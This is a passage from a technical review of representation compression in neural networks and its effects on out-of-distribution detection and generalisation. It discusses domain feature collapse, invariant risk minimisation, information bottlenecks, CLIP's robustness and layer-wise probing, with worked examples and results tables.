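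But the hospital would need slides in the new stain to fit such a probe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that identifying the few dimensions that matter usually requires unfamiliar data. It adds that detectors based on atypical vectors or low-confidence answers will always make some errors, because neither is equivalent to an input coming from another distribution.

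### The domain feature collapse theorem

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues set out to prove that training on a single kind of image makes such errors inevitable. Their theorem divides the input X into class features, which determine the label Y, and domain features, which are independent of the class features. All the training data come from one domain. If a representation Z is sufficient for the label and minimises the information bottleneck's loss, then

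I(domain features; Z) = 0.

The published proof compares representations that depend on the class features, the domain features or both. There is also a shorter route. Because the input determines the label,

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

Sufficiency fixes the first term on the right at I(X;Y), so the loss is smallest when the second term is zero. This is possible because Z could be the label itself. When the second term is zero, Z gives no information about the input beyond what the label gives. The label gives no information about the domain features, so Z can't give any either.

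The mathematics is sound, but each of its premises is open to question when applied to real networks.

The paper defines domain features as independent of class features, which excludes any property that is informative about both. Real images have many such properties. For example, the dye in a tissue slide makes the cell nuclei visible, so its shade can affect how well their shape shows. A photo of a corridor has no nuclei, so it differs from a slide in both its class and domain features. Even a representation that kept only class features could therefore give the photo an unusual vector.

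**Full compression.** Real networks need not reach the minimum, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They extend the argument to partial compression with *Fano's inequality*, which relates information to errors. Suppose half the test images are foreign, and D records which ones. The error rate e of any detector that uses Z must satisfy

H(e) ≥ 1 − I(D;Z),

where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If Z provides only 0.1 bits about D, the detector will be wrong at least 32% of the time. Conversely, an error rate of 5% proves that Z provides at least 0.71 bits. But a high error rate doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the detector may be using it badly. The paper concedes this too.

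The theorem concerns mutual information over the training population, which contains no foreign images. Suppose every training slide has a tint between 0 and 1, and one number in the vector is max(0, tint − 2). That number is always 0 in training, so it gives no information about tint there. A photograph with a tint of 5 would raise it to 3, which a detector could easily catch. Applying the theorem to foreign images therefore assumes that the encoder is as insensitive to unfamiliar tints as to familiar ones. Weight decay makes this more likely because it shrinks weights that don't reduce the loss, but feature contamination makes it less likely because it makes networks sensitive to irrelevant background features.

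### Handwritten digits and bowel tissue

How much real networks lose therefore has to be measured. Yang and colleagues used 11 datasets that each cover a single domain, such as satellite images, butterflies or tissue slides. They trained classifiers on about two-thirds of the classes in each dataset, then tested detectors on the remaining classes and on images from other domains, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs.

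The paper's headline result is an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits for a model trained on medical images. Its detailed results show that 53.0% is the average over eight foreign collections for a network trained on bowel tissue, and that the figure for digits is 38.2%. Even 38.2% is poor for images that no pathologist would mistake for tissue. Both figures come from softmax confidence, and the same network did much better with the Mahalanobis distance:

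| Foreign images | FPR@95, confidence | FPR@95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 38.2% | 27.7% |
| Textures | 96.1% | 13.2% |
| Average of all eight collections | 53.0% | 12.5% |

Confidence separated textures from tissue no better than chance, but the vectors evidently held enough information to separate most textures. The collapse was partial at most, and much of the failure came from the choice of score.

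A comparison using DINOv2 is better evidence that training on one domain does damage. With its original weights and a nearest-neighbour score, DINOv2 had an average FPR@95 of 0.9% on foreign images. After it was fine-tuned on each dataset's labels, the rate was 25.4% with the same kind of score.

Fine-tuning helped with new classes from the same domain, lowering FPR@95 from 79.7%, which is not far from chance, to 61.9%. A general-purpose representation easily separates butterflies from street numbers, but it may place an unknown species of butterfly very close to the known ones.

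### A filter with its own representation

Each representation is better at a different part of the job, so Yang and colleagues use both. Their two-stage filter works as follows:

1. Compute the input's vector with the original DINOv2 and measure the distance to its 50th nearest training image. Reject the input if this distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of the training images fall below.
2. Pass the remaining inputs to the fine-tuned classifier, and apply an ordinary OOD detector to its vector or output.

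With a ResNet-50 classifier and a nearest-neighbour detector, the filter reduced the average FPR@95 on images from outside the domain from 25.8% to 2.5%, but the rate for new classes within the domain stayed at about 64%. DINOv2 gives the detector a second route from the input, so the data processing inequality no longer limits it to the information the classifier kept.

DINOv2's training data may have included images like the foreign ones, which would make the test too easy. The researchers therefore also tested it on chest X-rays, which they considered unfamiliar to the model. With bowel tissue as the familiar domain, DINOv2's FPR@95 on the X-rays was 0.1%.

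The filter requires the hospital to run two networks on every image, and its threshold rejects about 1% of ordinary inputs by design. It also works badly if the training images include outliers. One collection of rock photographs contained a marble countertop, and outliers like this raised the threshold so much that FPR@95 on foreign images was still 52.5%. Lowering the threshold from the 99th to the 98th percentile reduced this rate to 27.9%.

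### Domain-sensitivity collapse

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, describe the problem in terms of geometry, which they could measure directly. In *domain-sensitivity collapse*, nearly all the variation in a network's vectors lies along the directions that separate the training classes. Images from outside the training domain then produce only small differences in the other directions, and these differences barely affect ordinary distances.

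For example, suppose two ordinary slides are 1 unit apart in the class directions, and a foreign tint adds a difference of 0.05 in another direction. The total distance rises only from 1 to about 1.001. The Mahalanobis distance can amplify the difference. If ordinary slides have a variance of 0.0001 in that direction, the tint adds 0.05²/0.0001 = 25 to d². But software often adds a small constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable. With a constant of 0.01, the tint adds only about 0.25.

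The researchers trained ResNet-50 on eight single-domain datasets and compared the effective rank of its vectors with the number of training classes. FPR@95 in this table is measured on foreign images using the Mahalanobis distance.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 46,650 | 6 | 5.2 | 1% | 12.7% |
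| Clothing | 31,500 | 7 | 6.2 | 3% | 6.3% |
| Food | 50,250 | 67 | 65.3 | 2% | 52.2% |
| Kidney tissue | 108,060 | 5 | 5.3 | 7% | 3.7% |
| Yoga poses | 2,307 | 4 | 4.5 | 65% | 30.2% |
| Satellite images | 14,625 | 7 | 8.1 | 7% | 13.7% |
| Waste | 2,310 | 6 | 79.0 | 77% | 14.5% |
| Rocks | 1,245 | 5 | 307.9 | 90% | 46.5% |

In six datasets the effective rank was close to the number of classes, as in neural collapse. The waste and rock datasets were exceptions, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the variety within each class. For example, the photographs of one type of rock include both close-ups and whole formations in a landscape, and a network can't easily map such different images to one point.

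That explanation is reasonable, but the amount of training could also be the cause. The three datasets with the most variance within classes are also the three smallest. Every network made 300 passes through its data in batches of 256, so the rock network received about 1,500 updates and the kidney tissue network more than 120,000. The rock network may have collapsed less because it had fewer updates. Training on equally large samples for the same number of updates would separate the two explanations.

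The table also shows that effective rank is a poor guide to how well a detector works. The rock network had by far the highest rank and nearly the worst detection, while the kidney network had the best detection with a rank of about five. Comparing datasets is a weak test of the theory, though, because foreign images resemble some training sets more than others. A more direct measurement compared the energy of familiar and foreign images outside the main class directions. The foreign images had more in 28 of 30 runs on the six collapsed datasets, which suggests that the signal had become faint but had not disappeared.

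### Teacher-guided training

If ordinary training weakens these directions, a different training objective might preserve them. *Teacher-guided training* uses DINOv2 as a fixed "teacher" and the classifier as its "student". For each training image, the method takes the teacher's vector, subtracts the average vector and removes the directions that separate the class averages. The remainder mostly reflects differences within classes, such as lighting and texture.

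For example, suppose the teacher's vectors average (3, 1) for tumours and (1, 1) for healthy tissue. Only the first number separates the classes, so the method removes it. A slide with the vector (3, 1.4) leaves a remainder of (0, 0.4). A small extra network then tries to predict the direction of this remainder, u, from the student's vector, and training minimises

cross-entropy + λ(1 − cos(prediction, u)).

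In the main experiments, λ was 1. The student can reduce the second term only if its vector contains information that it would not have learned to keep from the labels alone. After training, the hospital would discard the teacher and the extra network, so the classifier would run as fast as before.

With ResNet-50, the average FPR@95 on foreign images fell by 11.6 percentage points for the Mahalanobis distance, from 25.6% to 13.9%. It fell by 10.8 points for another distance-based score and by 12.3 points for the nearest-neighbour score in the results table, although the abstract gives 12.9. The teacher's FPR@95 with the Mahalanobis distance was 1.1%, so the student closed about half of the gap. The FPR@95 on new classes within the domain also fell, from 70.1% to 59.1% with the Mahalanobis distance, but a detector with that many false alarms would still be of little practical use.

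The researchers changed the training objective but kept the architecture, so these results support the idea that the objective causes part of the failure. The role of rank is less clear. On bowel tissue, effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1 and FPR@95 fell from 12.7% to 0.7%. On yoga poses, effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but FPR@95 rose slightly, from 30.2% to 31.7%. Extra directions help only if foreign images differ from familiar ones along those directions.

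The student also never trains on images from other domains. It has to learn the relevant features from ordinary variation within one domain, which may explain why it falls well short of the teacher. When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, the Mahalanobis score improved by less than a point, perhaps because there was little left to learn from the teacher.

### Missing familiar features or new ones?

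Detectors that use a classifier's output to flag unfamiliar images often work reasonably well, even though the classifier has no features for most unfamiliar things. Dietterich and Guyer proposed the *familiarity hypothesis*, that these detectors succeed mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the network detects anything new. For example, an image of a corridor contains no cells, so the slide classifier's cell features respond weakly, the class scores stay low and the detector rejects the image.

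In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Dietterich and Guyer found that images of known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of the other classes strongly activated about six. They also blurred objects in photographs to identify the features that depended on the object. For the unfamiliar image with the lowest top score, about 6.2 of the total drop of 7.5 came from weaker responses in object features that normally raise that score.

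The hypothesis predicts two kinds of mistake. If something covers part of a familiar object, the detector may reject the image as new. If a photograph shows a familiar object next to an unfamiliar one, the familiar object keeps the score high and the detector misses the unfamiliar one. For example, it could pass a slide of ordinary tissue that also contained an unknown parasite.

Unfamiliar classes that share many features with known ones should also be hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently assigns inputs from a new class to a similar known one. This effect fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since almost any detector would have more trouble with similar classes.

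Evidence from distance scores is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis. If unfamiliar images activate fewer features, their vectors should be shorter, and detectors should be more likely to flag shorter vectors as unfamiliar. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that detectors using the Mahalanobis distance can do the opposite. When the researchers shrank the vectors of unfamiliar images to about half their length, the detector accepted all of those images as familiar. The hypothesis may still hold for detectors that use the highest class score, the kind Dietterich and Guyer mainly studied.

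*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is named after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions, which are reddish, then measured how reliably detectors ranked a photograph with ink marks on the skin as more unusual than an ordinary one. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the detectors, did 31.5% better with red ink than with black.

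Most of the 40 detection methods tested did worse when the added object's colour differed from that of the lesions. Methods based on internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points, and those based on confidence lost 1.5, though many of the confidence-based methods were already weak.

An experiment with chest X-rays suggests that the classifier's task causes the effect. With networks trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, small bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers trained new networks on images with darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect.

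A detector that responded only to missing features should have trouble detecting ink of any colour, because the lesion is still visible. The results for black ink fit that explanation, but the results for red ink suggest that a detector can also respond to something added if the network already has features that react to it.

Anthony and colleagues propose a different mechanism for the detectors that use internal features. The differences between ink colours lay mostly in directions where ordinary images vary a lot (correlation 0.47), and the Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight. They used photographs containing colour charts to find the five most colour-sensitive directions, then removed those directions from the feature vectors. This narrowed the gap between ink colours for several methods. Varying the colours of the training images had inconsistent effects.

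The marks that were harder to detect also reduced the classifiers' diagnostic accuracy, by 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 for black ink.

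## Can discarding more information help under new conditions?

The failures described so far mostly came from missing features, but a classifier can also fail because it kept a feature and relied on it after conditions changed. Discarding that feature during training would have prevented the failure.

### One classifier, two possible futures

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels using equal numbers of photographs of each. In these photographs, the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the animal 95% of the time. The animal's shape, as the network perceives it, identifies the animal correctly 80% of the time, and errors in the two cues are independent. When the cues disagree, the background is right 83% of the time. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow the background and ignore shape.

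In one possible future, the photographs come from a new country, where the background matches the animal only 20% of the time. In another, a cheaper camera blurs the animals, so shape identifies them correctly only 55% of the time, while the background still does so 95% of the time.

| Rule | Training | New country | Blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 95% | 20% | 95% |
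| Follow shape | 80% | 80% | 55% |

Discarding the background gains 60 points in the new country and loses 40 points on the blurred photographs. Both futures are compatible with the same training data, so a method that uses only those data must return the same rule for both, and choosing well requires outside knowledge. If exactly one of these two futures will happen, relying on shape is the better choice when the new country has more than a 40% chance.

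Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) make the same point more generally in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Without some limit on the new conditions, no method can guarantee an error rate below 100%, because under some conditions every label could be the opposite of the classifier's answer.

The table assumes the readout stays fixed. In the new country, the harm comes from the weight the readout gives to the background, not from the background's presence in the vector. With labelled photographs from that country, you could refit the readout and reach 80% whether or not the encoder kept the background. But if the encoder discarded the background, no new readout could exceed 55% on the blurred photographs. The case for discarding is therefore strongest when you won't have labelled examples from the new conditions.

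### Looking for features that stay reliable

The outside knowledge can come from how the data were collected. Developers usually pool and shuffle their training data, but *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) keeps the data from each *environment*, such as a country or hospital, separate. Suppose the background identifies the animal correctly in 80% of photographs from one country and 90% from another, while shape does so in 80% from both. The background's reliability varies between countries, so it may be even lower somewhere else.

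*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for a representation on which the same readout is the best one in every environment. With encoder Φ, readout w and average loss R_e in environment e, it aims to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in each environment separately.

An encoder that keeps only shape satisfies this condition, but one that keeps only the background breaks it, because the best readout's confidence would be 80% in one country and 90% in the other.

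Enforcing the condition exactly is difficult, so the practical version uses a penalty. It multiplies the network's score by a number w, fixed at 1, and minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is nonzero in any environment where scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss. A network that uses only the background and is always 85% confident has derivatives of 0.087 and −0.087, because it is overconfident in one country and underconfident in the other. For a network that uses only shape and is 80% confident, both derivatives are zero.

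Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits like those described earlier, where colour is a shortcut that fails in the test. Plain training scored 17.1% on the test images and IRM scored 66.9%, out of a possible 75%. A network trained on greyscale versions of the images reached 73.0%, so removing a misleading feature by hand still works better if you know what it is.

The proof behind the method applies only to linear models, and it requires the stable features to have the same relation to the label in every environment. The environments must also differ from each other in enough ways. The number required can be about twice the number of inputs, so a model with 100 inputs might need 200 environments. Two were enough for the digits, but the proof does not cover that result, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for non-linear networks.

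### Adding an information bottleneck

Ahuja and colleagues identified a common situation in which IRM does not help, where the stable feature determines the label completely. Suppose shape is always +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the background usually has the same sign. The score

shape + 0.5 × background

then has the right sign for every training photograph in every environment. If the loss counts only mistakes, the invariance condition can't rule this score out. But a cow on an extreme new background with a value of −3 would get a score of −0.5 and count as a camel.

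An information bottleneck can remove the background from a representation of an animal image by selecting the most compressed of the accurate representations. If the background matches the animal 90% of the time, recording both shape and background takes 1.47 bits, while recording shape alone takes 1 bit and is just as accurate.

The bottleneck would make the wrong choice by itself in the earlier example, where each cue takes one bit and the background predicts the label better. Ahuja and colleagues therefore use both penalties and minimise

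Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² + γ Var(Φ)].

The variance of the score stands in for its information content, which is hard to calculate. Combining invariance and compression provably works in linear versions of both situations. For classification, the stable features must stay within the range they covered in training, but the background can leave its range. If the stable features can leave their range, no algorithm can guarantee success.

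The table gives their accuracy on images from new conditions. The digit's shape determines the label in the first row but is only partly informative about it in the second.

| Test | Plain training | Bottleneck only | IRM only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape decisive | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, shape partly informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
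| Terra Incognita (wild animals) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The bottleneck improved on plain training in all four tests, which is direct evidence that discarding information can help. The invariance penalty was less dependable, and on both collections of photographs the bottleneck did better without it. In a synthetic classification task, the combined method had an error rate of 0% with three environments but 43% with six, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone with six. The penalties seem hard to balance, even in the simple settings the theory covers.

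### Later tests of invariance

Other researchers have found more basic problems with IRM. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) constructs a non-linear predictor that almost satisfies the penalty because it behaves well on nearly all the training data. On inputs far from those data, where IRM was supposed to help, the predictor behaves just like a plainly trained model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can do worse than plain training even when the input is only two bits.

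In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than plain training on another set of coloured digits, although training on grey images worked perfectly. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) made a broader comparison across seven datasets, tuning every method with equal care. No method, including IRM, beat plain training by more than about a point on average.

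*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a variant called ZIN, which uses auxiliary information to divide the data into environments when nobody has recorded them. That would make the method easier to apply, but it doesn't address the objections above.

### When tumours are more common in one hospital

An older approach gives the representation the same overall distribution in every domain, so that nobody could tell from a set of vectors which hospital the slides came from. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved a limit on this approach in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*.

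Making vectors from different conditions look alike can force errors when a label is more common in one condition than in another. Suppose 10% of slides show a tumour in one hospital and 50% do in another. If the vectors have the same distribution in both, any readout will output "tumour" equally often in both, say for 30% of slides. It must then be wrong on at least 20% of the slides in each hospital. A different rate can shift errors from one hospital to the other, but the two error rates always add up to at least 40%.

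Zhao and colleagues' theorem also covers distributions that match only approximately:

error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

Here d_Y measures how much the label frequencies differ between the domains, and d_Z measures how much the vectors differ (both are square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence). The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Equal label frequencies remove this bound but don't ensure success, because the encoder could match the tumours from one hospital with the healthy tissue from the other.

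IRM doesn't require the vectors to have the same distribution, but it would have a different problem with these hospitals. Suppose cells look abnormal in 80% of tumour slides and 20% of healthy slides. An abnormal-looking slide then has an 80% chance of being a tumour in the second hospital but only a 31% chance in the first. The best readout for cell shape therefore differs between the hospitals, so the invariance condition would reject cell shape too, even though the 80% and 20% rates are the same in both.

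### Invariance to things that matter

Training can also make a classifier's answer insensitive to changes that should affect it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using an invertible network similar to i-RevNet. They took the class scores from the network's final vector for one image, combined them with the rest of the final vector for another, and ran the network backwards. Each resulting image looked like the second image, but the network classified it exactly as it had classified the first.

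Because the network was invertible, it kept the information people could see in these images, but its class scores didn't reflect it. The researchers attribute this partly to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence for the label but not for using all of it. They proposed a loss that also penalises any information about the label left outside the class scores. Like metamers, these images show that the insensitivity exists but not how often it causes mistakes on real inputs.

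### An agent that looks at a few patches

In *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tang and Ha (2020) tested AttentionAgent, which plays simple video games and is designed to ignore most of its input. At each moment it divides the screen into patches, selects the most important ones with a voting procedure, and chooses its action based only on those.

In a driving game, the agent mostly selected patches along the edges of the road. It drove about as well as before when the researchers changed the brightness, added bars at the sides of the screen or put a red blob in the scene. In a game about dodging fireballs, it survived when they raised the walls, changed the floor texture or added floating text. Tang and Ha report that conventional agents failed to generalise to the altered driving scenes. But those agents had about 1,000 times as many trainable parameters, so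 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring patches.

The agent failed when the researchers replaced the grass beside the road with online videos. When they used random noise instead, it selected patches of noise and ignored the road. Even an agent trained from the start with the noisy background attended only to the noise. This second agent still got round the track, though not very well, apparently by using the number of patches it selected on each side to work out where the road was.

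The failures point to a general weakness of selective attention. Ignoring the background protects the agent only if it can still recognise what to ignore, which it learned to do under the old conditions.

### When the background is informative

Most tests of robustness to backgrounds resemble the new country in the cow example. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) also tested the equivalent of the blurred photographs. They pasted ten kinds of objects onto coloured backgrounds or photographs of scenes, and in training they usually paired each kind with a particular background. One test paired objects and backgrounds at random. The other always used each object's usual background but degraded the object with effects such as blur, fog and snow.

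| Method | Colours, random background | Colours, degraded object | Scenes, random background | Scenes, degraded object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 29.1% | 95.2% | 35.4% | 71.9% |
| IRM | 31.7% | 94.2% | 34.3% | 71.0% |
| Group DRO | 40.9% | 90.6% | 34.2% | 68.2% |
| Fish | 41.1% | 92.7% | 36.9% | 71.3% |
| Ying and colleagues' method | 43.0% | 92.0% | 36.8% | 73.9% |

Fish is a training method that favours updates helpful in several environments at once. With coloured backgrounds, every method that beat plain training on the first test did worse than plain training on the second. With scenes, IRM and Group DRO did worse than plain training on both tests, although IRM's losses of about one point are within the usual variation between training runs.

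Across 170 networks for each type of background, the correlation between the two test scores was −0.94 for colours and −0.88 for scenes. These figures probably overstate how strict the trade-off is, because 110 of the networks in each set used Ying and colleagues' own method with different settings, and those settings directly control how much the network relies on the object or the background.

Their method adds two kinds of training image: objects on random backgrounds, and backgrounds with the object blacked out, where the network has to name the background. The aim is to represent object and background in separate directions and to give the background a small weight, so that it matters mainly when the object is unclear. With scenes, this beat plain training on both tests, so the trade-off can sometimes be avoided.

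In the cow example, such a system could follow shape in sharp photographs and background in blurred ones. This rule would score 80% in the new country and 95% on the blurred photographs, but only 80% on the training photographs, so ordinary training would not produce it. The encoder would also have to keep information about how blurred each photograph is, which a strict information bottleneck would discard because blur gives no information about the animal in training.

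### Effective dimension and transfer

Researchers can also compare networks by measuring how compressed their representations are and seeing which networks do better on new tasks. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* with five types of network trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, weight decay and optimiser, but every network reached at least 88% accuracy on familiar test images. They then fitted linear probes to recognise the unfamiliar classes of CIFAR-100.

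Their main measure, *effective dimension*, differs from the effective rank described earlier. It estimates how many directions the vectors of a single class spread out in, giving more weight to the examples that matter most for separating the classes. Networks with a lower effective dimension on familiar images did worse on the new classes. The plots on Chou and colleagues' conference poster agree with the paper, with correlations between dimension and probe accuracy of 0.68 to 0.95, although one sentence on the poster states the opposite. The result supports the evidence from the tunnel effect that compression hurts transfer.

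The researchers also examined widely used ImageNet networks that come in an older version and a newer, more accurate one. Effective dimension, combined with a related measure, usually ranked the older version higher. Across 14 network designs and nine new datasets, this combination correctly predicted which version would do better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), compared with 37% for ImageNet accuracy. The method failed on the two largest vision transformers, where it was correct in 1 of 9 and 4 of 9 comparisons.

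Untrained networks have a very high dimension but generalise badly, so the measure is useful only for comparing networks that have already learned the original task about equally well. It also did not predict accuracy on noisy or pixelated versions of the original images, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

These limits help reconcile the result with the successes of the information bottleneck. Chou and colleagues tested new classes with a newly fitted readout, which can use any feature the encoder has kept and give little weight to the rest. Ahuja and colleagues tested the old classes with the old readout, which keeps using a misleading feature if the encoder supplies it. Extra information is much more likely to help in the first situation.

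### What a widely robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what a system must have learned if it copes with a very wide range of shifts. They define an *agent* as anything that makes a decision from observations to score well on a known measure, which includes classifiers. A *causal model* specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities, so it can predict what happens when an outside intervention changes one of them.

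The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable without regard to the others (for example by fixing its value, shifting it or hiding it from the agent), and random mixtures of these. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent makes the best decision under every such shift, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that affect its score.

The proof relies on finding where the best decision changes. Suppose a doctor gains one point for treating a sick patient, loses one for treating a healthy patient and gets nothing for leaving a patient untreated. The patient comes from an ordinary ward with probability q, and otherwise from a ward where someone has eliminated the disease. Patients on the ordinary ward are sick with unknown probability p, so the chance that this patient is sick is qp, and the doctor should start treating when qp passes 50%.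 If the doctor switches at q = 62.5%, p must be 80%. Repeating this with other interventions reveals the other probabilities and which variables cause which.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent copes with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe.
- Someone tells the agent which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much.
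- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions do.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. The theorem also excludes some finely balanced cases in which a variable never affects the expected score.

If the agent's decisions score slightly below the optimum, the reconstructed model is approximate. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links.

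The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its decisions across all the shifts contain the same information as one. The theorem doesn't show that a network stores the model in a form that a probe could read. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that optimises only its immediate result can be competent without learning how its actions change the world.

What the cow classifier must retain depends on which shifts it will face. To do as well as possible both in the new country and on the blurred photographs, it must retain how shape and background each relate to the animal. But if only the backgrounds will ever change, the theorem doesn't apply, and the classifier can drop the background without losing anything it will need.

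## What makes a representation keep more?

The most direct way to make an encoder keep more features is to train the network on a task that needs them. Refitting the readout only makes better use of the features the encoder has already kept.

### What a broader task adds

Suppose the hospital trains its network to predict both the label and the pathologist's written report, which mentions the rare cell whenever the slide contains it. In the earlier example, recording the cell took 0.00147 bits per slide but gave only 0.00033 bits about the label, so the best encoder dropped it at β = 3. Recording the cell now gives the full 0.00147 bits about the target, because the target includes the report. Any β above 1 therefore favours recording it, even though the cell is as rare as before.

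Even a richer report can't teach the network to track stain colour, because the colour never varies in the hospital's slides. The network would need slides from other laboratories. A broader task also makes more features compete for the same capacity. Such competition kept Gu and colleagues' small networks from learning the rarer biographies. A broader task therefore works best in a network large enough to hold the additional features.

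### Why CLIP copes with unfamiliar images

CLIP's training was broader than an ImageNet classifier's, with 400 million web images instead of about a million, and captions instead of class labels. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which difference explains why CLIP copes so well with distribution shifts.

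More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so the researchers compared models by *effective robustness*,

ρ = A_shifted − b(A_ImageNet).

The two A's are a model's accuracies on shifted images and on ImageNet, and b gives the shifted accuracy typical of ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy. For example, such models typically lose 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later set of images collected using ImageNet's procedure, while CLIP loses 6. At 75% on ImageNet, a typical model would score about 63% on ImageNetV2 and CLIP about 69%, so CLIP's effective robustness would be 6 points.

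To test the effect of captions, the researchers traced 463,622 ImageNet photographs back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and collected the text people had posted with them. Networks trained on the photographs with this text were no more robust than networks trained on the same photographs with class labels.

They then took 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP-style training does produce robust networks, and trained a network on them with almost no text. The network learned first from the images alone and then from 1.7 million class labels, which the researchers got by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted images, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of CLIP-style training on the same images.

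The other possible causes did not explain the gap either. Training on a random subset of the images changed accuracy but not effective robustness, and neither the wording of CLIP's prompts nor its training objective made much difference. Fang and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes from the images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images from the web without paying anyone to label them.

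This is evidence against the argument about the pathologist's report, because a richer target made no difference when the images stayed the same. But the tests only measured how well the networks recognised ImageNet's classes in unfamiliar pictures. The captions may still have made the networks keep features that aren't needed to recognise those classes.

It is also unclear which property of the images matters. The two collections differ in many ways besides variety, and the networks in these experiments were far less accurate than CLIP. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treated the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

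One likely cause is that web collections already include many of the kinds of image assumed to be unfamiliar. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed drawings, paintings and similar images from a web collection and trained CLIP models on the photographs that remained. These models did much worse on drawings and paintings. Varied data may therefore help mainly by making fewer inputs unfamiliar, which helps the hospital only if someone has already collected slides like those it will handle.

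### The best place to read a large model

Large image models trained on varied data can still lose accessible information in their last layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, November 2026) reported nearly 90,000 linear probes on 15 such models and 18 datasets. All the models were *transformers*, which are stacks of similar blocks. Researchers usually probe the vector that leaves the last block. Odonnat's team also probed seven other points inside every block and calculated how much accuracy the best point would have added.

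One experiment fitted probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption got worse, the best point to probe moved to earlier layers, and its advantage over the usual point grew. This resembles the tunnel effect.

The average losses are small, however. The table gives mean accuracy over the 18 datasets for four networks with about 307 million weights each.

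| Network | Training | Usual point | Best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Class labels | 66.0% | 70.4% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| AIMv2 | Predicting images and text | 79.4% | 81.2% |

The gains differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. DINOv3 gained nothing on photographs of pets, because the usual point was already the best. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, DINOv2's accuracy rose from 4.8% at the usual point to 10.2% at another point.

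Harder datasets generally showed larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a probe that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Networks with more pretraining gained less, while network size had no significant effect. That fits the evidence from CLIP, although the networks also differed in design and objective.

These gains are upper limits because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best point by its accuracy on the test images. In 65% of cases, the best point was a vector from the middle of a block, which usually has more numbers than the block's output vector, so some of the gain may come from giving the probe more inputs. The last block was the most common location of the best point, so reading earlier layers is mainly worth trying when the inputs are unfamiliar.

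### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

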